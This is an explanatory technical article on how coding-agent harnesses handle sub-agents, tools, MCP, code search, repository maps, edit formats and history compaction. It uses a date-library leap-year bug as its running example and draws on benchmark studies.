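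Delegation makes it easy to work in parallel, but this often improves results only slightly. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had Codex build entire programs with and without sub-agents. On randomly chosen tasks, sub-agents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. On one hard task, rebuilding a database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with sub-agents. But a single agent reached 75% when given one extra instruction, to examine the original program's behaviour before writing any code. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and sub-agents added only 2 points. On that task, at least, most of the benefit seems to have come from more thorough checking, which a single agent can also do.

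Sub-agents can make an agent worse at ordinary bug fixes. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents with and without sub-agents on 354 tasks, including 100 from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human developers had checked. On those 100, Codex resolved 71% either way, but with sub-agents Claude Code fell from 83% to 59% and Kimi Code from 77% to 59%. In a larger task, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences. The main agent divided 22 of the program's commands among 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them, assuming they had two hours. Only two reported back in time. The main agent never combined or tested the work, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

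Sub-agents can also save money if they run on a cheaper model. In *Delegent* (2026), the main agent makes the edits while cheaper sub-agents find the relevant code, reproduce the bug and run the tests. Each returns a report of at most 150 words, so the main agent does not have to reread long search results at every step. Its instructions warn that reports can be wrong and require it to check any fact before a fix depends on it. However, the main agent never sees what a report leaves out. In the date library, a report that correctly described `is_leap` but omitted the second copy would pass the check, and the patch would still be incomplete.

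## What tools does the agent get, and does their design matter?

An agent's tools determine what actions it can take. mini-SWE-agent has one tool, bash, while Moatless Tools has 37. The 2024 SWE-agent paper found that the same model resolved far more tasks with purpose-built commands than with a plain shell. In most experiments from 2026, the choice of tools makes little or no difference to resolve rates, though it can still change the cost.

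### How a model calls a tool

Each tool definition that the harness sends with the messages contains a name, a description in ordinary language and a *schema*, which lists the tool's arguments and their types. An invented tool for reading files might look like this in JSON, a common notation for structured data:

```json
{
  "name": "read_file",
  "description": "Read a file and return it with line numbers.",
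  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": {"type": "string", "description": "Path from the repository root"},
      "start": {"type": "integer", "description": "First line to return"}
    },
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

To look at the leap-year rule, the model writes a call that fits the schema:

```json
{"name": "read_file", "arguments": {"path": "datelib/rules.py", "start": 12}}
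```

The harness checks the arguments, runs its own code for reading files and returns the lines as an observation.

The harness first has to separate the tool call from the rest of the model's reply. Many models now put calls in a separate structured field, a method known as function calling. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) credits OpenAI with introducing it at scale in 2023. Other harnesses search the reply for a pattern, such as a command between certain tags. SWE-agent has ten parsers, so the same tools work with models that write their calls differently. AutoCodeRover's model asks for searches in ordinary sentences, and a second model call turns the request into JSON. Rombaut calculates that this can add 15 model calls to a run.

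Tool definitions also cost money, because the harness sends them again at every step. Liu and Han measured the system prompt and tool definitions together at about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Providers discount text they have just processed, but the size of the discount varies. One provider in the study charged 29% of the full price and another charged 3%.

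### Four functions, one tool or many

Of the agents Rombaut examined, all those in which the model chooses the steps can read, search, edit and execute code. The table shows how three of them provide these functions.

| Function | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent in 2024 | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | `cat` or `sed` in bash | `open`, `goto`, `scroll_up`, `scroll_down` | `read` |
| Search | `grep` or `find` in bash | `find_file`, `search_file`, `search_dir` | `glob`, `grep` |
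| Edit | `sed` or a script in bash | `create`, `edit` | `edit`, `write` |
| Execute | any program in bash | ordinary shell commands | `bash` |

Some agents have many tools partly because they split these functions among several tools. Moatless Tools has separate tools for finding a class, a function or a piece of code, and another that searches by meaning. A typical session uses about 15 of its 37 tools. Some agents also have tools for other purposes, such as those in Codex CLI that let the model search for more tools during a run or ask for wider permissions.

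The number of tools is a poor guide to what an agent can do. AutoCodeRover has eight, for example, but they only read and search. Tools differ more in how much one call accomplishes and what it returns to the model.

### SWE-agent's interface

Yang and colleagues started from the problems models had in an ordinary Linux shell. Models used long chains of commands to move through folders, searches sometimes returned many irrelevant lines, and a bad edit produced no warning. Human programmers avoid many of these problems by using editors with line numbers and error highlighting. The team built something similar for models and called it an *agent-computer interface*. Its commands have few options, do a lot in one step and return short, informative feedback.

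**Viewing.** The `open` command shows at most 100 lines of a file. The viewer numbers each line and shows the file's full path, its total length and the number of lines hidden above and below. The model can scroll or jump to a line.

Princeton NLP's SWE-agent has one command that searches for file names and two that search for text, one in a single file and the other in a whole folder. A search with more than 50 results returns only a suggestion to use a more specific query. The folder search lists only the names of files with a match. According to Princeton NLP, showing more context around each match confused the model.

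The `edit` command takes the first and last lines to replace and the new text. A linter then checks the result. If the edit introduced a serious error, such as a missing parenthesis, the harness discards the edit and shows the model the error, along with the code before and after the edit. Otherwise, the viewer displays the changed lines.

**Feedback.** When a command prints nothing, the harness returns a sentence saying that it ran successfully and produced no output.

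In the leap-year run, SWE-agent's `edit` would have displayed the corrected line immediately, whereas `sed` printed nothing. The linter would not have caught a mistake in the leap-year rule, though, because an incorrect condition such as `year % 400 != 0` is still valid Python.

Yang and colleagues tested the parts of the interface with GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, changing one part at a time:

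| Part | Version tested | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full interface | | 18.0% |
| Viewer | 30 lines at a time | 14.3% |
| Viewer | whole file at once | 12.7% |
| Search | no search commands | 15.7% |
| Search | one result at a time | 12.0% |
| Editing | `edit` without the linter | 15.0% |
| Editing | no `edit` command | 10.3% |

Removing the editor hurt performance the most, because the model then had to rewrite whole files or use `sed`, which is awkward for changes that span several lines. Even with the editor, 51.7% of runs on the full SWE-bench included at least one failed edit. Attempts to edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but this fell to 57.2% after one failure, which helps explain why the linter was useful.

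A special tool can also make an agent perform worse. One search tool showed one result at a time, with commands for the next and previous match, like text editors made for people. The model tended to call `next` until it had seen every match, which could use up its budget, and it did better with no search commands.

The paper highlights a gain of 10.7 percentage points over a plain shell, but the comparison is not quite fair because SWE-agent's prompt included a worked demonstration and the shell agent's did not. Adding a demonstration raised the shell agent's resolve rate from 7.3% to 11.0%, which reduced the gap to 7 points. When neither agent had one, SWE-agent resolved 16.3% of tasks, 9 points more than the shell agent. The interface clearly helped in both comparisons. Some of the smaller differences in the table are less certain. For example, removing the search commands lowered the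 number of resolved tasks by only seven out of 300, or 2.3 points, while Liu and Han cite a study in which scores from ten reruns of an unchanged agent varied by up to 6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

### Writing code instead of calling tools

SWE-agent's commands do one thing at a time. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, had the model write a short Python program as its action instead, a method they called CodeAct. A program can repeat an operation, store a result or pass the output of one tool to another. Suppose the model wants to check the leap-year function on every century year from 1600 to 2400. With a tool that tests one year, it would need nine calls, but in Python it needs one action:

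```python
from datelib.rules import is_leap
for year in range(1600, 2401, 100):
    print(year, is_leap(year))
```

Wang, Chen and colleagues compared Python, JSON and a fixed text format as ways for an agent to write its actions. They tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, with at most ten turns per task. Python had the highest success rate, or tied for it, with 12 of the models. GPT-4 Turbo solved 74.4% of the tasks in Python, 53.7% in the text format and 52.4% in JSON, and needed about two fewer turns in Python. However, Claude Instant did better with JSON than with Python, and none of the eight open models solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format. The study is good evidence that code suits multi-step actions, but weaker evidence about fixing bugs, because the tasks were in areas such as travel planning and finance and none involved repairing a repository.

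The paper's first author, Xingyao Wang, also led the work on OpenHands. The 2024 version gave the model three main kinds of action: running Python, running bash and controlling a browser. Specialised tools were Python functions that the model could call from its own code. Wang's team added a function only if the model could not easily write the code itself or if the function relied on another model. One such function, adapted from SWE-agent and Aider, edited files, so OpenHands combined CodeAct with parts of an agent-computer interface. The newer OpenHands toolkit also offers separate tools, and its introductory example includes a bash tool, a file editor and a task tracker.

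The browser tool runs Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. The model can open pages, click, type and scroll, and it gets back the page's code, a screenshot and a list of open tabs. This could help it fix a date picker, where the bug may only appear after a click. At the time of Rombaut's study, OpenHands was the only one of the 13 agents with a built-in tool for interacting with web pages. OpenCode's tool can fetch a page but cannot click on it.

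### Adding outside tools with MCP

Software projects also depend on services outside the repository, such as issue trackers and databases. Anthropic introduced the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) as a standard way to connect agents to them. A service runs an MCP server that publishes a list of tools. The harness fetches the list with a `tools/list` request and shows it to the model. When the model chooses a tool, the harness sends the server a `tools/call` request and passes back the result. The service therefore doesn't need a separate integration for each agent. OpenHands, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cline and OpenCode all support MCP.

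The current version of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, no longer needs an opening exchange between harness and server, because every request carries the details the server needs (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). The protocol's draft specification also recommends that servers list their tools in the same order each time, which makes it easier to reuse text that the model provider has already processed.

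A long list of outside tools can be expensive, and the shell may already provide the same functions. GitHub's MCP server publishes 44 tools, but a model can also use `gh`, GitHub's command-line program. Alier Forment and colleagues compared the two using seven harnesses and five models. The agent had to find an issue, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. Two of the harnesses do not support MCP, and they completed every run with the command line.

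The cost comparison was inconclusive. Across 13 pairs of runs, the MCP version cost from 0.43 to 29 times as much as the command-line version. Failures were equally common with both, but failed runs accounted for 12.9% of spending with MCP and 2.2% with the command line. The MCP share had been above 40% until the researchers found a mistake in their setup. One server had received the name of a password variable instead of the password, so GitHub rejected every call. The agent finished anyway, and the log looked like that of an ordinary partial failure.

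This was a single task on a service that many models can already use from the command line. MCP may be more useful for a company's internal service, or when the server should hold a password that the agent's shell cannot read.

### Taking tools away in 2026

Liu and Han removed tools from Claude Code and ran it with Claude Opus 5 on 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified:

| Tools available | Tasks resolved out of 45, by run |
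|---|---|
| Standard set | 36, 35, 35 |
| No editing tools | 36, 37 |
| No shell | 34 |

Every result was within one task of the standard runs. The run without a shell is the most surprising, because the model could not run tests or reproduce a bug. In that run, the model used a median of about 10,000 private reasoning tokens per task, roughly twice as many as in the standard runs, which may have made up for some of the missing feedback.

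With only 45 tasks, this experiment could easily miss a moderate effect. Liu and Han estimate that it would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. But the run without a shell differed from the three standard runs on only 4 of 135 task outcomes, while the standard runs differed from one another on 6. None of the removed tools seems to have been essential, at least for this model.

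Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, tested more combinations. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.5, each with three sets of tools:

- the standard tools
- bash and tools for reading and searching, but no editing tools
- a single tool called `execute_code`, which runs Python and bash and keeps variables between calls

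Each agent attempted 100 SWE-bench tasks and 93 self-contained computing tasks three times with each tool set. Resolve rates differed by less than three percentage points between the sets, but costs varied more. On the computing tasks, Claude Code cost about 25% less with `execute_code` than with the bash set. On SWE-bench, Codex cost about 20% less with `execute_code` than with the standard tools. Codex called the model just as often, but it combined several operations in one script and returned less text from its longest outputs. Codex has no setting that disables its editing tool, so the researchers instructed it not to use the tool, and it almost always complied.

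Claude Code on SWE-bench was the exception. With only `execute_code`, it wrote 40% more output because it had to put every edit inside a script, and the extra output grew with the size of the edit. Total cost rose by about 14%, but that difference could be due to chance, and most of it came from tasks that the agent did not reliably solve with every set of tools. Editing tools can therefore still be worth their cost when an agent makes large changes.

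The model's skill with the shell matters too. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that predefined tools helped models that were weak at bash, while stronger ones managed with bash alone at lower cost. This probably explains much of the change since 2024, because GPT-4 Turbo struggled to edit files from the command line and newer models are much better at it. But some of SWE-agent's ideas have survived in simpler harnesses. For example, mini-SWE-agent also shortens long output and suggests a narrower search.

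Separate tools also let developers limit what a model can do. AutoCodeRover's model cannot change files during its search phase because none of its eight tools can edit them. Removing the editing tools from Claude Code does not prevent edits, since the model can still change any file through the shell.

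## How does an agent find the right code and change it?

The model first has to find the files and lines that must change, which is called *localization*. It then writes the change in a notation called an *edit format*. Eight of the 13 agents that Rombaut examined, including SWE-agent, OpenHands and Codex CLI, handle localization by giving the model general search commands and letting it work out where to look. The other five analyse the repository's structure or narrow the search in fixed stages.

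### Searching by name

At the start of a run, the model usually lists the files and uses `grep`, which prints every line that contains a given text or pattern. The model takes search terms from the issue and from its knowledge of how programmers name things. For example, if an issue is about 29 February 2000, the model can guess that some function has "leap" in its name, even if the issue never mentions leap years.

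Sometimes the model's guess leads it to only part of the problem, but it can take words for its next search from each observation. Suppose the second copy of the leap-year rule is in the function `_check_day` in `parse.py`. A search for "leap" misses it, but after reading the first copy, the model can search for `% 100` and find both.

Grep needs no preparation, works in any programming language and still works when the code is broken. It is also fast. *Better Call Grep* (2026), in which models wrote their own search commands to collect context for code completion, reports an average of less than 0.02 seconds per search. But grep treats code as plain text. In one Django task, a search for "resolve" returned 83 matches, with nothing to show which were connected to the bug.

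### Searching by structure

A parser can turn a source file into a *syntax tree*, in which every function, class and call is a separate node. A harness that indexes these trees can find the method named `process` without returning every comment that contains the word. AutoCodeRover does this for Python, and Prometheus does it for 20 languages.

A *code graph* adds links between the nodes, such as a link from a function to each function it calls. Prometheus stores its graph in a database and gives the model ten tools for following the links. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) gave Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent a separate tool, CodeGraph, which can return a function's source, its callers, the functions it calls and the code that a change to it might affect. In the date library, asking for the callers of `is_leap` would lead to `days_in_month` but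 not to the copy in `parse.py`, because neither copy calls the other.

OpenCode can get similar information from language servers, the programs behind "go to definition" in code editors. They handle types better than a syntax tree does, but OpenOxide's *Repo Mapping* notes that they take one to several seconds to start.

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents meaning. The harness computes one for each piece of code and one for the query, then returns the code whose embeddings are closest to the query's. This can match "February is a day short" with a leap-year function even if they share no words. Of the agents Rombaut examines, only Moatless Tools offers embedding search as a tool the model can call.

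AutoCodeRover can also use failing tests to locate a bug. It records which methods each test executes and gives every method an Ochiai score:

score = *f* / √(*F* × (*f* + *p*))

*F* is the total number of failing tests, *f* is the number of failing tests that execute the method, and *p* is the number of passing tests that execute it. Suppose only the test for 29 February 2000 fails, and it executes both `days_in_month` and `is_leap`. If 24 passing tests also execute `days_in_month`, its score is 1/√25 = 0.2. Only dates in February need `is_leap`, so perhaps three passing tests execute it, for a score of 1/√4 = 0.5. AutoCodeRover shows the model the five highest-scoring methods as a hint. The date library has no failing test at first, so someone would have to write one before these scores could help.

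### How much does structure help?

Grep has done surprisingly well against more elaborate methods. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Codex, which searched with grep, and LocAgent, which follows a code graph, using the same model on 274 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. In 83.2% of tasks, Codex's first five guesses included every function that the developers had changed, compared with 59.5% for LocAgent. The two harnesses differ in other ways too, so search may not explain the whole gap.

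Lin and colleagues then gave Codex information about the code's structure without adding a new tool. They inserted comments above functions and classes that listed links such as callers and parent classes, so ordinary searches and file reads would show them. This raised the figure from 83.2% to 85.4% and reduced the average number of tool calls from 35.3 to 33.7, but used about 10% more input tokens. Results also varied less between reruns.

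In one task, Codex had to fix wrong labels on a grid of images in Matplotlib, a plotting library. Without the comments, it found a private helper function, searched for the class that used it, got 47 matches and missed the right one. When the comments were included, the one on the helper listed the two functions that needed fixing.

Better localization also led to more repairs. Lin and colleagues took 80 tasks on which the two versions had chosen different functions and passed each version's choices to the same repair agent. It fixed 48 with the comments and 38 without. Over all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, that would be a gain of about two percentage points.

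They used comments partly because Codex rarely called an optional call-graph tool in a 20-task trial. *LARGER* (2026) similarly objects that separate graph tools fragment the search. Graphs can still save tokens on questions about structure. *Codebase-Memory* (2026) reports that an agent with a graph used a tenth of the tokens of one that explored files, although exploring files worked better when the answer depended on the full source code.

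Embeddings often beat keyword search on benchmarks, but Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings vs. Grep*, found that much of this lead came from how researchers had set up the comparison. Their baseline was BM25, a standard keyword ranking that gives rare words more weight. They scored each method from 0 to 1, with higher scores for ranking the files that developers had changed near the top. On issues from SWE-bench Verified, embeddings led by 0.121 when both methods searched files cut into 1,000-character pieces. When BM25 could search whole files, the lead fell to 0.034. When a language model also added likely function and module names to the query, BM25 moved ahead by 0.081. A coding agent does much the same when it guesses search terms from a bug report, such as "leap" for a bug that appears in February.

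Xue and colleagues also tested agents with different search tools on 96 tasks. The share of tasks in which the agent edited exactly the right files varied by only about four percentage points between grep in a shell, a keyword index and an embedding index. On 30 of those tasks, the share ranged from 3% to 30% across setups with three different models. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a better model helps more than a better search tool. Embeddings may still be useful, since combining them with BM25 ranked files better than either did alone.

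Some harnesses search the code before the run and put the results in the first prompt. A wrong file can then do more harm than a missing one, because it stays in the model's context and the model can often find a missing file itself. *CodeGrep* (2026) therefore penalizes wrong files more heavily than missing ones when scoring retrieval. Its specially trained retriever scored above 0.8 on 43% of tasks, compared with 7% each for BM25 and an embedding model.

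### Aider's repository map

In Aider, the model cannot run searches, so the harness sends it a map of the repository's most relevant functions and classes. Aider's *Building a better repository map with tree sitter* (2023) explains that the map shows the lines that define them, including function parameters, but leaves out most of the code inside. Aider builds it in five steps:

1. **Parse.** Tree-sitter, an open-source parsing tool, finds where each file defines a name and where it uses one.
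2. **Link.** If one file uses a name that another defines, Aider adds a link from the first to the second.
3. **Weight.** Aider gives each link a weight based on the name and the number of times the first file uses it.
4. **Rank.** PageRank, the algorithm Google developed for ranking web pages, scores the files.
5. **Fill.** Aider divides each file's score among the definitions it uses, then adds definitions to the map in order of score until the token budget is full.

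A link's weight starts as the square root of the number of uses, so that a name used hundreds of times does not dominate. Aider then multiplies it by every factor that applies:

| Condition | Factor |
|---|---|
| The conversation mentions the name | 10 |
| The name has at least eight characters and looks like several words joined together | 10 |
| The name starts with an underscore, which usually marks it as private | 0.1 |
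| More than five files define the name | 0.1 |
| The file that uses the name is in the chat | 50 |

PageRank imagines a reader who follows links at random and sometimes jumps to a new file. A file's rank is the share of time the reader spends there:

*R*(*i*) = (1 − *d*) *p*(*i*) + *d* [ Σⱼ *R*(*j*) *w*(*j*, *i*) / *W*(*j*) + *D p*(*i*) ]

Here *w*(*j*, *i*) is the total weight of the links from file *j* to file *i*, and *W*(*j*) is the total weight of all links out of *j*. The sum covers every file with outgoing links, and *D* is the combined rank of the files without any. The reader follows a link with probability *d*, which is 0.85 by default in NetworkX's *pagerank*, the function Aider calls. A jump lands on file *i* with probability *p*(*i*). If no files are in the chat or match something mentioned there, *p* is the same for every file. Otherwise, *p* is above zero only for the files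 that are or do.

This example uses four files from the date library. `parse.py` uses `make_date` from `api.py` and `month_name` from `names.py`. `api.py` uses `days_in_month` from `rules.py`. Aider also counts uses of a name within the file that defines it, but this example ignores them to keep the arithmetic short. All three names are long and contain underscores, so the links start with equal weight.

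With an empty chat, every file gets the same base amount *b* from random jumps. Nothing links to `parse.py`, so its rank is *b*. It passes on 0.85 of that, split equally between the two files it uses, `api.py` and `names.py`, so each has a rank of *b* + 0.425*b* = 1.425*b*. `rules.py` has a rank of *b* + 0.85 × 1.425*b* = 2.211*b*. The ranks add up to 1, so *b* is 0.165.

If the user adds `parse.py` to the chat and asks why `make_date` rejects a date, all random jumps go to `parse.py`. Its link to `api.py` then has ten times the weight of its link to `names.py`.

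| File | Empty chat | After the user's question |
|---|---|---|
| `parse.py` | 0.165 | 0.399 |
| `api.py` | 0.235 | 0.308 |
| `names.py` | 0.235 | 0.031 |
| `rules.py` | 0.365 | 0.262 |

Aider next divides these ranks among the definitions. `make_date` gets 10/11 of the rank of `parse.py`, or 0.363. `days_in_month` gets the full rank of `api.py`, 0.308, and `month_name` gets 0.036. The map leaves out `parse.py` itself because the model already has its full text. If the map has room for only two definitions, they will be `make_date` and `days_in_month`, which lead the model towards the faulty rule in `rules.py`.

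The factor of 50 for files in the chat largely cancels out, although OpenOxide calls it the most effective of these adjustments. It multiplies the weight of almost every link out of such a file, and PageRank then divides each weight by their total. According to the specification in Docs.rs' *repo-mapper 0.0.1*, the only links it doesn't multiply are weak ones that Aider adds from a file to itself for definitions that nothing uses. In the example, the chat changes the ranking through the random jumps and the factor of 10 for `make_date`.

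The map's default budget in 2023 was 1,000 tokens. Aider builds a map from a set number of definitions, estimates its length, and retries with more or fewer definitions until the map is within 15% of the budget. Important files such as the project's README come first, whatever their rank.

In its 2024 run on SWE-bench Lite, Aider identified the correct file in 70.3% of tasks. Codex ranked the correct file first in 91% of the tasks that Lin and colleagues used from the same benchmark, but it ran on a much newer model, so the two figures are of little use for comparing repository maps with grep.

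### Four ways to write the same edit

Suppose `rules.py` contains only two functions. In a *whole-file rewrite*, the model returns everything, including the function it did not change:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

def days_in_month(year, month):
    if month == 2:
        return 29 if is_leap(year) else 28
    return 30 if month in (4, 6, 9, 11) else 31
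```

A *search-and-replace block* contains only the old text and its replacement:

```
datelib/rules.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0
=======
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

A *unified diff* is the format that `git diff` produces. The line with the @ signs says that the hunk, or block of changes, covers five lines starting at line 1, both before and after the edit:

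```diff
--- a/datelib/rules.py
+++ b/datelib/rules.py
@@ -1,5 +1,5 @@
 def is_leap(year):
-    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0
+    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
 
 def days_in_month(year, month):
     if month == 2:
```

A *string-replacement tool call* works like the search-and-replace block, but the model sends the two texts as arguments:

```json
{"name": "str_replace_editor",
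 "arguments": {
   "command": "str_replace",
   "path": "datelib/rules.py",
   "old_str": "year % 100 != 0",
   "new_str": "(year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)"}}
```

### How edits go wrong

Whole files are the easiest format for a model to write, and Aider's *Editing format* says the tool uses them by default for unfamiliar models. They also use the most tokens, since changing one line of a 2,000-line file means writing out the other 1,999 again. A model may replace unchanged code with a comment such as "rest of the file unchanged". If the harness saves that reply as it is, the file loses the code that the comment replaced, such as `days_in_month`.

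Unified diffs depend on line numbers, which language models often get wrong. If the harness uses a wrong number, it changes the wrong lines. A stricter program first compares the diff's surrounding lines with the file and rejects the diff if they do not match.

String replacement avoids line numbers, but the old text has to match exactly one place in the file. The match can fail because the model left out a comment, changed the indentation or used an outdated version of the file. The text can also match more than once. If both copies of the leap-year rule were in `rules.py`, `year % 100 != 0` would appear twice, and the model would have to include a neighbouring line to identify the right one.

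Many agents nevertheless use exact string replacement. Rombaut found that five of the 13 agents he studied had adopted it independently. One of them is SWE-agent, whose `edit` command took line numbers in 2024. The format is short, and the harness can check that the text to be replaced appears exactly once before changing the file. If the check fails, the file stays intact and the model gets an error it can act on in the next step. *SWE-Tester* (2026) uses search-and-replace blocks for similar reasons, and because they can change any part of a file, including the imports and constants that whole-function replacement can't edit.

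Agentless gives Anthropic's models an odd version of this tool. Every call reports success, whatever the model wrote, and the script extracts and applies the edits afterwards. The tool call is just a convenient way to get the edits in a fixed structure, and the model gets no feedback on whether the text matched.

One disadvantage of tool calls is that quotation marks and line breaks in code must be escaped inside JSON. In an Aider benchmark reported by Willison (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 60.5% of tasks when it wrote code in Markdown and 54.1% when it put the code in JSON. The difference for one version of GPT-4o was only 0.4 percentage points. These models are now old, and the penalty may be smaller for newer ones.

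### Experiments with edit formats

The best-known experiment comparing edit formats is from 2023, when GPT-4 Turbo often replaced code with comments such as "add logic here". Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a benchmark of 89 tasks designed to provoke this. Each task required the model to move a method out of a large class and make it a separate function. With search-and-replace blocks, GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% and left such comments in 12 tasks. With unified diffs, it scored 61% and left them in four.

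The benchmark mainly checked that the function had moved and was still about the same length, so it measured omitted code better than correctness. Aider also told the model to leave out the line numbers that diffs normally include and then treated each hunk as a search and replacement, so both formats found the code by matching text. Aider's explanation is that diffs are familiar from training data and look like input for a program, which discourages informal comments. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly.

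How the harness applied edits also mattered. When a hunk did not match, Aider tried again with looser rules, such as ignoring a consistent difference in indentation or splitting the hunk into smaller ones. Turning off this retry produced nine times as many editing errors on an older set of exercises. Asking the model to rewrite whole blocks of code rather than scattered lines also helped, and errors rose by 30% to 50% without that instruction.

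A more recent comparison trained models on each format instead of relying on prompts. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder and tested it on five sets of editing tasks:

| Format | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Whole code | 57.1% |
| Unified diff, located by line number | 33.2% |
| The same, with line numbers added to the source | 37.7% |
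| Diff located by matching text, with just enough context to be unique | 45.7% |
| Diff located by matching text, with at least three lines of context | 54.4% |
| Diff that replaces whole functions | 57.3% |

Line numbers caused most of the trouble, even when the model could read them in the source. Rewriting whole functions worked about as well as rewriting whole files, perhaps because whole functions resemble the complete code in training data. Cheng and colleagues also trained models to choose whichever was shorter, a diff or the full code. This was about as accurate as always rewriting the full code, and it cut cost and waiting time by over 30% on long code. The largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters, so leading models may well handle line numbers better.

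Another approach gives every line a short code, or *hash*, computed from its contents. The model identifies the lines to replace by their hashes, so it does not have to copy the old text. _can1357 (2026) tested this on 15 models in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, changing only the edit tool. According to Septryana (2026), Grok Code Fast 1 improved from 6.7% to 68.3%, and Grok 4 Fast was equally accurate with 61% fewer tokens. The weakest models gained the most. The 6.7% score suggests that the old format prevented most of the edits the model could otherwise make, so a gain this large is unlikely for a model that already writes valid edits. When Liu and Han removed Claude Opus 5's editing tools, it resolved about as many tasks as before.

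### Architect mode

A model that is good at solving a problem may still be bad at writing the solution in a strict format. Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks* found that complex formats often made GPT models write worse code, as well as malformed edits. Aider's *architect mode* therefore splits the work between two model calls. In the first, the architect describes the change in any form, such as "in `is_leap`, also accept years divisible by 400". In the second, the editor turns that description into edits that Aider can apply. Users can pair a model that reasons well with a different one that follows formats reliably.

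In early 2025, DeepSeek R1 as architect and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as editor led Aider's polyglot benchmark, which tests programming in several languages, with about 64%. Willison (2025), in *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet then took first place on its own with 64.9%. Its run cost $36.83, significantly more than the pair's, so a good pairing could nearly match a newer model for less money. But the two entries used different models, so they do not show how much of the pair's score came from splitting the work.

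## How does an agent keep track of long work?

The leap-year run took seven calls to the model, but a run on a larger task can take a hundred or more. The harness resends the whole message list at every step, so each call costs more than the last, and eventually the list may not fit in the context window. Most harnesses therefore shorten the list at some point, which developers call *compaction*.

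### The cost of resending history

Suppose the instructions, tool definitions and issue together take up *p* tokens, and each step adds *d* tokens of replies and observations. The first call sends *p* tokens, the second sends *p* + *d*, and call number *k* sends *p* + (*k* − 1)*d*. Over *n* steps, the model reads this many input tokens:

*np* + *d*(0 + 1 + … + (*n* − 1)) = *np* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

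With *p* = 2,000 and *d* = 1,500, a run of 50 steps uses 100,000 tokens for the opening text and 1,837,500 for the history, or 1.94 million in total. A run of 100 steps uses 7.63 million. Doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the total, because the history term grows with the square of *n*.

Nearly all the text the harness sends is repeated from earlier prompts. The hundredth prompt is 150,500 tokens long, and the harness has sent each of those tokens about 51 times on average. A 128,000-token context window would be full at step 85, and the run could not continue without compaction.

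### Prompt caching

When a model processes a prompt, it computes internal values for each token that depend on all the tokens before it. With *prompt caching*, the provider keeps these values and reuses them for the next prompt, up to the first token that differs. *Silent and Costly* (2026) reports that cached input costs roughly a tenth of the normal price and that caching can cut waiting time by up to 80%.

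Agents are well suited to prompt caching, since each prompt normally consists of the previous one plus one new step. In the 50-step example, the model reads 75,500 tokens for the first time and 1,862,000 from the cache. With cached tokens at a tenth of the full price, the input costs as much as 261,700 full-price tokens, a saving of 86%. The 100-step run costs as much as 897,950 full-price tokens, or 3.4 times as much as the 50-step run. As runs get longer, the effect of doubling the number of steps approaches a fourfold increase in cost, because the cost of the history still grows with the square of the number of steps.

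InfoQ (2026), reporting on OpenAI's description of Codex CLI, says that caching makes the work linear instead of quadratic. This fairly describes the new text the provider has to process, which only doubles in the example, from 75,500 to 150,500 tokens. But the customer still pays for each cached token at every step. *Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 8,058 Claude Code and Codex sessions in which 95.6% of input tokens came from the cache. Even at a discount, these tokens made up about 59% of the bill.

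A small change near the start of a prompt can remove the caching discount on everything after it. Codex CLI once had a bug that listed MCP tools in an inconsistent order, which caused cache misses even though the tools were the same. OpenHands keeps the fixed part of its system message separate from the details of each conversation, so conversations can share the cached part.

### Four ways to shorten the history

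SWE-agent can replace old observations, such as the outdated copy of `rules.py` in the leap-year run, with a short note, while keeping the first observation and the most recent few. The model's commands remain, so it still has a record that it read `rules.py` and can read the file again if necessary.

Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI and OpenCode have a model summarize older messages once the history passes a threshold. A summary can preserve a conclusion, such as "`is_leap` is fixed; `parse.py` has a second copy that still needs fixing", in far fewer tokens than the observations behind it. But like a sub-agent's report, it can leave out something the model needs. Gemini CLI makes another model call to check whether the summary has lost anything important. OpenCode first removes tool outputs older than the most recent 40,000 tokens, and writes a summary only if that is not enough.

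A harness with separate phases can start each phase with a fresh message list. Prometheus does this and clears some lists before a retry. AutoCodeRover limits its search phase to 15 rounds and shows at most three results in full for each search. These designs keep prompts small without a summary, but the programmers have to anticipate what the next phase will need.

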